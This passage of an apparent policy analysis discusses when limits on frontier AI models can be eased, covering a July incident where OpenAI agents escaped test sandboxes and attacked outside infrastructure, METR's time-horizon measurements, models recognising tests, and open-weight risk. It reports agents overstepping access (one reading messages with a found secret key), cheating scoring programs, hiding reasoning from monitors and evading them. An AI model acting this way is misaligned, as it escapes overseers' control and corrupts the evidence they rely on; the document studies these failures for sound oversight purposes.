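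Part of that gap may reflect skill, since a better hacker completes more of the attacks it begins. Even so, nobody could have predicted the second result from the first. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticised OpenAI for leaving such findings out of its launch announcement, although the system card included them. OpenAI also warned in the card that Astra's perfect score did not show that it would respect every boundary in real use.

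Training on similar material can make a test even less informative. OpenAI said it had not built training exercises for Astra to match the scope test. For GPT-6 Cyber, however, The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), citing CyberScoop, says training included a simulation of the July incident. If so, some of the improvement may come from practice on this type of problem. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and OpenAI detected this more often in Astra's reasoning than in Sol's.

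OpenAI also ran a broader simulated test, in which Astra and Sol each redid the last step of 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had previously given to models. A monitoring model flagged 34 of Astra's answers and 73 of Sol's for seriously overstepping. In one of the flagged answers, Astra had found a secret key while investigating a fault and used it to read messages without asking permission. This test is better evidence about everyday work than the scope test, because OpenAI did not design the tasks around one known failure.

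OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber narrowly, through its Daybreak programme, which gives vetted defenders two levels of access. OpenAI says Daybreak Blue offers general models for defensive work and Daybreak Red offers models trained for hacking. Selected Red customers got GPT-6 Cyber first, with the others to follow over several weeks. Some security researchers complained that the limits on Blue put defenders at a disadvantage.

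On the same day, OpenAI made the older GPT-5.6 Cyber available to every Red customer, even though it went out of scope about 79 times as often as the newer model in the test. OpenAI evidently considered more than the scope score when deciding access. The older model was less capable and OpenAI had more experience with it, so a violation was more likely but would probably do less harm.

### Longer restriction or better containment

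There is good evidence that ordinary mistakes caused much of what happened in July. OpenAI gave its agents a shared server and shared login details, set tasks that nobody could complete, and kept the test running after an alarm. The versions customers use also have protections that the test lacked. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could cut a model's tendency to attack test infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, when run on some of the July transcripts, would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

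Capable models can also help with the repairs. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber and other models to attack its own systems in controlled tests. The agents escaped from isolated environments, and OpenAI used what it learned to patch software and tighten network limits. Developers can keep learning this way while a model is closed to the public.

But the fixes made so far have not lasted well. The early July fixes held for about a day, and the September escape came after two months of tightening. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to ask whether a developer's planned fixes address the root causes, including whether particular training runs taught the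 behaviour.

Monitoring may also become less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read. Astra also sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI has not found Astra doing this in ordinary use, but a containment plan that depends on reading a model's reasoning will work less well if models continue to reveal less in it.

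Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence, and thought it might be the last one people get. That is a reason for longer restriction, but only if the restriction covers internal testing. The break-in happened even though OpenAI had never offered the research model to the public. A longer delay before release would have made things worse if OpenAI had used the time to run more tests in the same sandboxes.

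The July incident therefore supports tighter limits on training and testing more than it supports keeping finished models from customers. For those internal limits, better containment is the right remedy, as the containment reading holds, but a developer cannot rely on it as soon as that reading implies. OpenAI's condition for ending the September pause was its own confidence in its safeguards, and it had presumably been confident on 7 July as well. A better condition would be that an outside team, using the strongest available agents, had tried and failed to escape from the new environment. GPT-6.1 Astra is different because the problem was the model's own behaviour, so a stronger sandbox would not be enough to justify releasing it. OpenAI would need to show that the model stays within its authority on many kinds of task, including some not modelled on the July incident.

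## Measuring how long AI systems can work alone: does knowledge from tests accumulate?

The argument for easing limits depends on each round of testing adding to what people already know. METR's time-horizon series is a good way to check this, because METR has applied much the same method to dozens of models, the oldest from 2019. The series tracks the length of tasks a model can complete without help. This length is relevant to several dangers, since a cyberattack or a research project takes many steps, but it does not measure danger directly.

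People have learned a lot from METR's work about how fast models improve, but much less about what the newest models can do. The newest models are the ones developers have to decide whether to restrict.

### From timed tasks to a single number

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, which has four steps:

1. Researchers collect self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity.
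2. They pay skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as possible. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded.
3. They run the model on each task several times and record how often it succeeds.
4. They fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.

The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model has a 50 per cent chance of success. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter length at which that chance is 80 per cent.

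The curve is logistic. If *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, and *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, then *p*/(1 − *p*) = (*h*/*t*)^β, where β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose β is 1, so that doubling a task's length halves the odds of success, and *h* is 4 hours. The model then has a 67 per cent chance on a 2-hour task and an 80 per cent chance on a 1-hour task, so its 80 per cent horizon is 1 hour. Its 99 per cent horizon is under two and a half minutes. METR does not report 99 per cent horizons, partly because doing so would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

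The people METR times have about five years' relevant experience on average, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They have never seen the project, so METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would usually be faster.

A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a 50 per cent horizon does not mean an even chance on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker who can retry a task many times would gain less than one would expect from the curve, because the model cannot do some tasks at all.

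### What METR has gained

In the original series, which went from GPT-2 to the models of 2025, the 50 per cent horizon doubled about every seven months. In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that would take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also removed or rewrote tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on.

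The table shows how the estimates changed for four models. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Model | First version (minutes) | Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

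The extra tasks made the estimate for Opus 4.5 more precise. The top of its interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available. Once a developer withdraws a model, testers can no longer re-measure it with better tools.

METR also found and fixed its own mistakes. In March, METR (2026) corrected an error in the regularisation, a setting that keeps the fitted curve from following chance variation too closely. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and affected older models less. METR publishes its data and analysis code, so outsiders can look for further errors.

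In November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) rechecked METR's estimates, which had treated each task's human time as exact and ignored the people who tried and failed. Counting the failed attempts makes the tasks look harder and raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. If the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as they differed from each other, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. It could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility that remains untested.

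So the growth rate is much better established than any single horizon, but it is harder to interpret than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the 228 tasks with 26 models, without assuming that a task's difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs to do it. The paper found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models crossed most of that easier range between GPT-4 and early 2025, so some of the growth in those years probably reflects the choice of tasks.

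For decisions about access, the growth rate is useful mainly for planning, because a developer can use it to estimate when to expect a model that needs stronger protection. To decide whether a model it has just trained needs that protection, the developer needs to know that model's own level, which is a less reliable number than the growth rate.

### When models outgrow the tasks

METR can measure a model's horizon only if the model fails some of the tasks. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and that METR's estimate of 12 hours came with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

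METR then tested an early version of Mythos Preview and could say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long, and METR now warns that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks. If a company's policy required stronger protection at 24 hours, this result could not have shown whether Mythos Preview needed it.

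The long tasks also had the weakest data on how long people take. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

Cheating also made it hard to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR looks for runs in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. Counting those runs as successes gives a longer horizon than counting them as failures. METR published three estimates for this model, ranging from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours depending on how it treated those runs, and did not consider any of them robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a difference equivalent to about 20 months of progress at the growth rate METR has measured since 2023, one doubling every 131 days.

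How to score a cheating run depends on what the result is for, so better statistics can't settle the question. A customer who wants working software would count the run as a failure, and cheating does not show that the model could have done the work honestly. But finding a fault in the scoring program is a hacking skill, so someone worried about the July break-in would not treat the same run as evidence of weakness.

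Even models that METR could have measured may lack a result. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and by the summer METR had not published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3.

### A longer set of tasks

METR (2026) wrote in its February progress report that it had to build harder tasks because most of the original ones took people eight hours or less. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure", as the rest of the title states.

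Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says METR's update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially on tasks a program can check, but the models did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

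Still, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish. When people have to grade each answer, testers get fewer results, and the graders may disagree.

Agents perform much better on tidy tasks than on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents complete research tasks for the company's staff. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The October figures imply a 50 per cent horizon of roughly two hours, compared with at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring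 training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam concludes from data like these that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do at work, and that the gap between the chart and actual performance is widening. He thinks the need for automatic scoring favours clear-cut tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* adds that very few of METR's tasks penalise mistakes, that none involve other AI agents, and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. METR itself says that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work.

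These are good reasons not to read a 16-hour horizon as two days of an employee's work, but they do not show that models have stopped improving at real work. By October, OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could handle at that success rate more than doubled in seven months.

The criticism also applies less to hacking than to research. An exploit either works or it doesn't, so much of an attacker's work resembles METR's tidy tasks. But real targets may have defenders who notice mistakes, which is one of the conditions missing from the tests.

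### How long an estimate of risk lasts

The UK's AI Security Institute has tracked the length of the cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete. It first estimated that this length doubled every eight months, then revised the estimate to 4.7 months. By May 2026, the newest models had exceeded the faster trend.

Suppose a government had planned to tighten its rules when models could handle tasks four times as long as the current ones. Task length would have to double twice, which would take 16 months under the first estimate and 9.4 months under the second. Because models were ahead of both trends, the government would have had even less time to prepare. The institute did nothing wrong in revising its estimate, but a government that relied on the original one would have lost at least half a year of warning.

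A company's judgement that its models are below a threshold can go out of date just as quickly. Anthropic has drawn a line at the point where AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, Anthropic said in an August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached that line, and invited METR to check. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.)

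After 11 weeks of study, METR concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, although a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. Its best guess was that Anthropic's own use of AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold already. That is open to dispute, because the threshold counts only the part of the speed-up that AI causes.

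Anthropic's August judgement therefore lasted about two months before an outside group cast serious doubt on it. It may have been wrong from the start, since METR dated the faster growth from October 2025, ten months before Anthropic published its report. Testing more often would help if the judgement was right at first and then went out of date, but if it was already wrong when the company made it, the remedy is better evidence or a more independent judge.

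### Models that recognise a test

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that signs of a model recognising it was being tested rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent during an experimental OpenAI training run.

Newer models, including Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, also suspect tests more often than the models before them.

This can make a pass less informative. In the worked example, the model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous and the test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models. If a dangerous model recognises the test 2 per cent of the time, and behaves well whenever it does, the test still catches 78 per cent and a pass lowers the chance of danger to 2.6 per cent. If it recognises the test 20.6 per cent of the time, the test catches only 63.5 per cent and the chance after a pass is 4.3 per cent, just above the 4 per cent at which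 the developer should keep its restriction. A pass would therefore justify opening the model only in the first case, even though the test questions are the same in both.

The calculation assumes the worst, because a model that recognises a test may behave as it would have anyway. Recognising a test is a serious problem when testers want to know whether a model will obey its limits or is hiding an ability, but it matters little when the model is trying its best at a hacking task. It can also make behaviour worse, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool a scorer.

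On the other hand, the measured rates may be too low. Testers usually find evaluation awareness by reading a model's written reasoning, and a model might recognise a test without writing that down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra's 50 per cent horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes when it had to answer without first writing out a chain of thought (CoT). The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might exceed 7 minutes by 2028. A model that can do this much without written reasoning can presumably also recognise a test without it.

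### Better evidence, and what it costs

Harder tasks will help for a while. If METR built a set with tasks up to 16 times as long as the best current model's time horizon, and horizons kept doubling every 131 days, models would reach the set's limit in about 17 months. Timing people on long tasks is slow and expensive. Having three people attempt one 40-hour task would take 120 hours of skilled work, and some of them might fail. But METR can reuse those times for every later model, as long as the answers do not leak into training data, so this part of the work accumulates.

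Researchers can also look inside a model for the pattern of activity associated with detecting a likely test, then suppress it and see whether the model behaves differently. A large change would show that the model's original passing result was unreliable. Finding no change would be reassuring only if they had suppressed the right pattern, which they may have to search for again in the next model.

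Measuring real use avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's figures come from work its staff wanted done, so a model is less likely to identify it as a test, and the staff can set harder tasks as models improve. But the mix of tasks changes over time, which makes October's figures harder to compare with March's. Monitoring also can't replace testing beforehand, because it can find a danger only after someone has begun using the model.

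Outside evaluators with access to a company's internal records can learn things that no public test would show. At Anthropic, METR saw scores for unreleased models, data on training and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that three of the unreleased models had finished training between July and October. METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

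The public could check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to keep the information from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had removed material, but other researchers cannot build on evidence they cannot see. The US testing centre has also reportedly stopped publishing its assessments, so more of what evaluators learn stays with the companies and a few outsiders. The World Internet Conference wants coordinated evaluations that produce comparable evidence others can review. It found that most of the 24 countries it assessed were relatively weak in testing and verification.

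### What carries over to the next model

Testing methods stay useful the longest. METR's timed tasks, checks for cheating and corrected statistics can all help evaluate models that nobody has built yet. The Boston laboratory trial's result applies only to models from mid-2025, but others could repeat the trial with 2026 models, with less risk of making the same design mistakes.

Safeguards carry over in part from one model to the next. Anthropic can train a new classifier on the jailbreaks it collected from an old model, but it has to test the safeguard again, because a stronger model may be vulnerable to different jailbreaks and do more damage when one works.

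Threat models, meaning accounts of who might cause harm and by what steps, also remain useful. A list of the steps in a network attack stays accurate when a stronger model is developed, but it can become incomplete, as OpenAI found in July when hundreds of agents worked together.

Test scores remain reasonable evidence about the model that was tested, although better software can improve its performance. They don't carry over to its successor, and neither does a clearance, because it compares one model's score with a threshold. Easing limits is therefore easier to justify for an old model that its developer still offers than for the new one replacing it. Trends carry over partly. They can suggest when a clearance will need replacing, but the UK institute's revisions show that the date may come much sooner than expected.

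## Open-weight models: when a limit loses its effect because others have released the capability

A limit on a model can lose its effect once others release the same capability, even if nobody has learned anything reassuring about the model itself. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai published the parameters of GLM-5.2, which does about as well on the UK government's short hacking tasks as GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity. Anyone can now download a model with that level of skill, so blocking hacking requests to GPT-5.3-Codex prevents much less harm than it did when OpenAI launched the model in February, even though the model is as dangerous as before.

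### Marginal risk and the debate of 2024

This is an argument about marginal risk, meaning only the risk that a release adds. The idea became prominent when researchers and officials were arguing over whether companies such as Meta should publish their models' parameters. A policy brief described in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) had urged people to compare open models with closed ones or with older technologies. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this into six steps:

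1. Say who might misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Find out how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters.
4. Show what open models add to the existing risk.
5. Work out how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The risk that open models add can differ greatly between kinds of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues judged that in 2024 open models added little to the danger of attackers finding software flaws automatically. Other tools for this had long been available, and there was no evidence that attackers had succeeded with an open model. They judged the added risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had existed for years, but people could train an open image model to depict a specific person, and many such models ran on a phone.

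Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had incomplete analyses. Those studies neither established nor ruled out an added risk. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with the tools people already have.

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, applied the same standard in a report to the president, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restricting open models or to rule out restricting them in future. NTIA advised the government not to restrict them "at this time" (*Policy Approaches and Recommendations*), but to monitor the risks and stay ready to act. It wanted officials to measure how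 long open models take to match the abilities of the leading closed ones. It also admitted that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after someone had developed or released a dangerous model.

### Policy since then

The US government has left open-weight models largely alone. The voluntary review that the White House introduced in August 2026 covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, according to people familiar with it, cited in Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Officials may still review an open model later if its abilities jump, but they could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

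In November the Trump administration was considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service. The plan is meant to discourage companies from relying on Chinese technology, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading a model.

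China may end up restricting open models more than the United States does. In October, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). The criteria include training with at least 10²⁶ calculations, having at least two trillion parameters, and ranking in the world's top ten. Foreigners could still use Chinese models online. The public consultation was to run until 15 November, and the final rules will determine whether developers need approval to publish parameters abroad. If they do, the lag between open and closed models could grow, at least outside China.

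### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the frontier between January and late May 2026. It used an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been clearly better.

To decide whether a model was "clearly better", Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It treated an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead at least 5 per cent of the time. If catching up instead requires the open model's own score to be higher, the lag is six months. Epoch thinks even six months may be an underestimate. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones, and closed developers sometimes hold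 back their best models.

A general index may be a poor guide to hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older.

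The institute also tested the open-weight models on the simulated network attack it had used for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. Combining the two kinds of test gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The network attack is weaker evidence than the short tasks because the institute has only a few simulated networks.

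The open models were also cheaper. One long run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards had little effect, since the testers just asked again when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks.

Later results do not show open models catching up further. The British and American testing centres found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models at hacking, The Decoder reported. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that the best open model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on an index of cybersecurity tests. Lyptus Research had earlier estimated the lag at 5.7 months. These estimates use different tests, so they cannot show whether the lag changed over the summer.

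A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as the British institute estimated, a model four months behind can handle tasks only about 55 per cent as long as the leading model can, and a model seven months behind only about 36 per cent as long. The difference is greater after a sudden jump such as Mythos Preview, and the institute warned that its results did not predict how soon open models would match Mythos. CAISI, the US testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 was less capable at hacking than even Opus 4.8, which the public could already use. So GLM-5.2 weakened the case for limits on the models of early 2026, but did little to the case for limits on Mythos.

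### What this does to the worked example

In the original calculation, open release was the better choice in the second period only if the chance of danger was below 4 per cent. Suppose a rival has published a similar model, so 70 per cent of the loss of 150 would happen anyway. Opening the developer's own model then adds a loss of only 45. Open release is worth 10 minus 45 times the chance of danger, and restriction is still worth 4, so open release is better if that chance is below 13.3 per cent. The original chance of danger, 10 per cent, is below this threshold, so the developer no longer needs a test to justify opening the model.

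The table shows the value of each plan, counting only the loss that the developer's own release would add.

| Plan | No similar model available | 70% of the loss would happen anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Open release at once | 5 | 15.5 |
| Restriction in both periods | 8 | 8 |
| Restriction, then open release if the model passes the imperfect test | 10 | 12.1 |
| Restriction, then open release if the model passes a perfect test | 13.4 | 13.4 |

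Releasing immediately is now better than waiting, even for a perfect test. Waiting gives up 6 in the first period, while the test's findings are worth only 3.9. Immediate release is better whenever more than 56 per cent of the loss would happen anyway.

But this calculation leaves the benefits of opening the model unchanged, even though people who can download a similar model to do harm can also use it for useful work. Suppose the rival's model already provides 70 per cent of the extra benefit of open access. Opening the developer's model is then worth only 1.8 more than restricting it, instead of 6, and the acceptable chance of danger returns to 4 per cent.

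A capability's availability elsewhere therefore supports easing a limit only if it reduces the added harm of release more than the added benefit. This is plausible in some cases, since a bank may refuse to run a foreign model that a criminal would use. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their six steps do not weigh benefits against risks, so a finding of low marginal risk does not by itself justify a release.

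Nobody has measured the 70 per cent share, and it would differ between dangers. In June, Anthropic argued that much weaker models could do everything Amazon's jailbreak had obtained from Fable 5. If so, the share for those tasks would be close to 100 per cent. It would be much lower for a complete attack on a network, where GLM-5.2 stalled well before the end.

### Who made the capability available

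The argument becomes circular when several developers use it. Suppose two developers are about to publish similar models, and the expected loss if they do is 15. Each claims that 70 per cent of this loss would happen anyway because of the other's release, so each counts only 4.5. Together they account for 9, and neither takes responsibility for the remaining 6. If both held back, there would be no loss.

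If a developer is the first to publish a model with some capability, its argument that holding back would have no effect rests on a prediction that a rival will publish one too. Its own release may make that happen sooner, because other developers can study the model and build on it. A government could avoid this problem by restricting all developers at once, but no government has authority over both Z.ai and OpenAI.

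Delay may be useful even if others are certain to release the capability. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders with the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers get similar tools. How useful the lag is depends on how fast defenders work. Project Glasswing had produced few repairs after five months, which suggests that a lag of four to seven months is short.

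Security fixes can even help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so software makers now need to deliver fixes faster as well as find flaws sooner.

The effect of a limit also depends on how the rival released its model. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor and withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. Once a company has published the parameters, it can ask a website to stop distributing them, but people can still share copies. The French company Mistral once released a model through a file-sharing system designed to work without central control.

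In the worked example, if monitoring and withdrawal would prevent half of the loss, the acceptable chance of danger is 8 per cent for a hosted model but still 4 per cent for a downloadable one. A developer therefore cannot justify publishing a model's parameters just because a rival hosts a similar model, since the rival or a government could still withdraw the hosted one.

A comparison at the time of release can also go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of DeepSeek's R1. Its better reasoning makes misuse more practical if jailbreaks still work, and users can weaken its protections through further training. The framework proposes setting triggers for new evaluations. Once a model is in circulation, such evaluations could warn defenders and inform decisions about its successor, but they could not undo the release.

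### The case for open models at the frontier

Judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add to what already exists, makes it easier to justify releasing one that trails the frontier than one that leads it. The developer of the most capable model can't argue that other models already pose the same danger. OpenAI used similar reasoning in August 2025, when it released GPT-OSS, its first open language model in years. It approved the release partly because the model was less capable than the leading closed models, including GPT-5, which it launched two days later.

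Ben Brooks objected to this in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). He argued that keeping the most capable models behind paywalls because of speculative risks could create "digital feudalism", in which people depend on services they cannot properly inspect, adapt or control. His concern is similar to Howard's about licensing, but it applies even if companies all choose to keep their best models closed without government involvement.

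Open models also have practical benefits. A hospital can run one without sending patients' data to the developer. Scientists can repeat an experiment years later, even if the developer has stopped offering the model. Kapoor and colleagues add that if many services depend on one company's model, a single flaw can affect them all. These benefits exist at any level of capability, and Brooks argues that a rule that open models must always stay behind denies them to users of the best models.

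The strongest reply is that a delay does much less harm than an irreversible mistake. In the worked example, restricting a harmless model for one period produces a loss of 6, while opening a dangerous one produces a loss of 150. *Some thoughts on open-source AI (copied over from a recent twitter thread)* suggests that open models should ideally be a year or two behind, so that people can evaluate the risks and prepare. In that post, terrorists are a smaller concern than states such as North Korea gaining the ability to kill on a vast scale. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) supports openness where people can manage the risks, but warns that it can undermine safety if nobody can monitor misuse and respond to it.

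Brooks called the risks speculative in 2025, but the risks from hacking no longer are. His argument is still strong for models whose dangerous abilities are modest or already common, and for abilities such as mathematics that offer little to an attacker, but it is much weaker for a model that can take over a poorly defended network by itself. However, a delay of one or two years is much longer than the current lag, and a company cannot create such a delay by holding back its own model while others publish theirs after a few months.

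### Defenders who have to ask permission

Some security researchers complain that access tiers put defenders at a disadvantage to attackers. Defenders who follow the rules have to use a model that blocks some of their work, or apply for a less restricted one and wait. Attackers can download an open model and train it to stop refusing requests. They may not need to, since Kimi K3 helped the government testers develop exploits without refusing.

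According to The Next Web, Hugging Face avoided the problem in July by using GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article thought this overstated the benefit, because criminals, unlike hospitals, can change tactics in a week.

The complaint that limits hinder defenders is most convincing for work that open models already do well. When Claude Code refused to explain how a worm was stealing login details, it withheld help that an attacker could probably get elsewhere, so the refusal mostly hindered defenders. When only the strongest closed models have an ability, a vetted defender still has an advantage over an attacker using an open model, and lifting the limit would help attackers as well as defenders. Developers could test the best open models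 every few months and unblock whatever those models already do reliably and cheaply.

Faster vetting would help too. Anthropic aims to vet applicants for its lowest level of access within two days, which is still a long wait during an attack. An open model needs no approval, but attackers can use it too. Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that open models added little to the danger of automated searches for software flaws, on the assumption that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers.

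## Rules written to change with evidence: the EU, California and company policies

Laws and company policies on frontier AI rest on assumptions that can go out of date, and several set out how they can be revised. They differ in who can make changes and what evidence a change requires.

### The EU's computing threshold

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act puts a model in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act also presumes that a model belongs in the class if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations (individual calculations) to train it.

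A developer can contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it presents no systemic risk despite being over the threshold, according to Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog. The European Commission can also designate an individual model as presenting systemic risk. Its developer can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but has to give reasons that have arisen since the decision. These rules come close to writing the argument for easing limits into law, with the burden of proof on the developer.

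The Act also requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms or hardware have become more efficient. The Commission would do this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online edition of the law as amended to 27 July 2026, still gives the threshold as 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

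### Lighter duties for a model like one already assessed

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it but Meta did not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate developers and fine them for breaking the Act.

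Before releasing a model, a developer that follows the Code identifies and tests for the model's risks, decides whether they are acceptable, and reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The developer has lighter duties if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". It makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a model could qualify for lighter duties on biological risks but not on hacking.

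A model can serve as the reference if it meets these conditions:

1. It went on the market before the Commission published the Code in July 2025, or its developer has completed the full assessment, found the risk acceptable and sent the AI Office a report.
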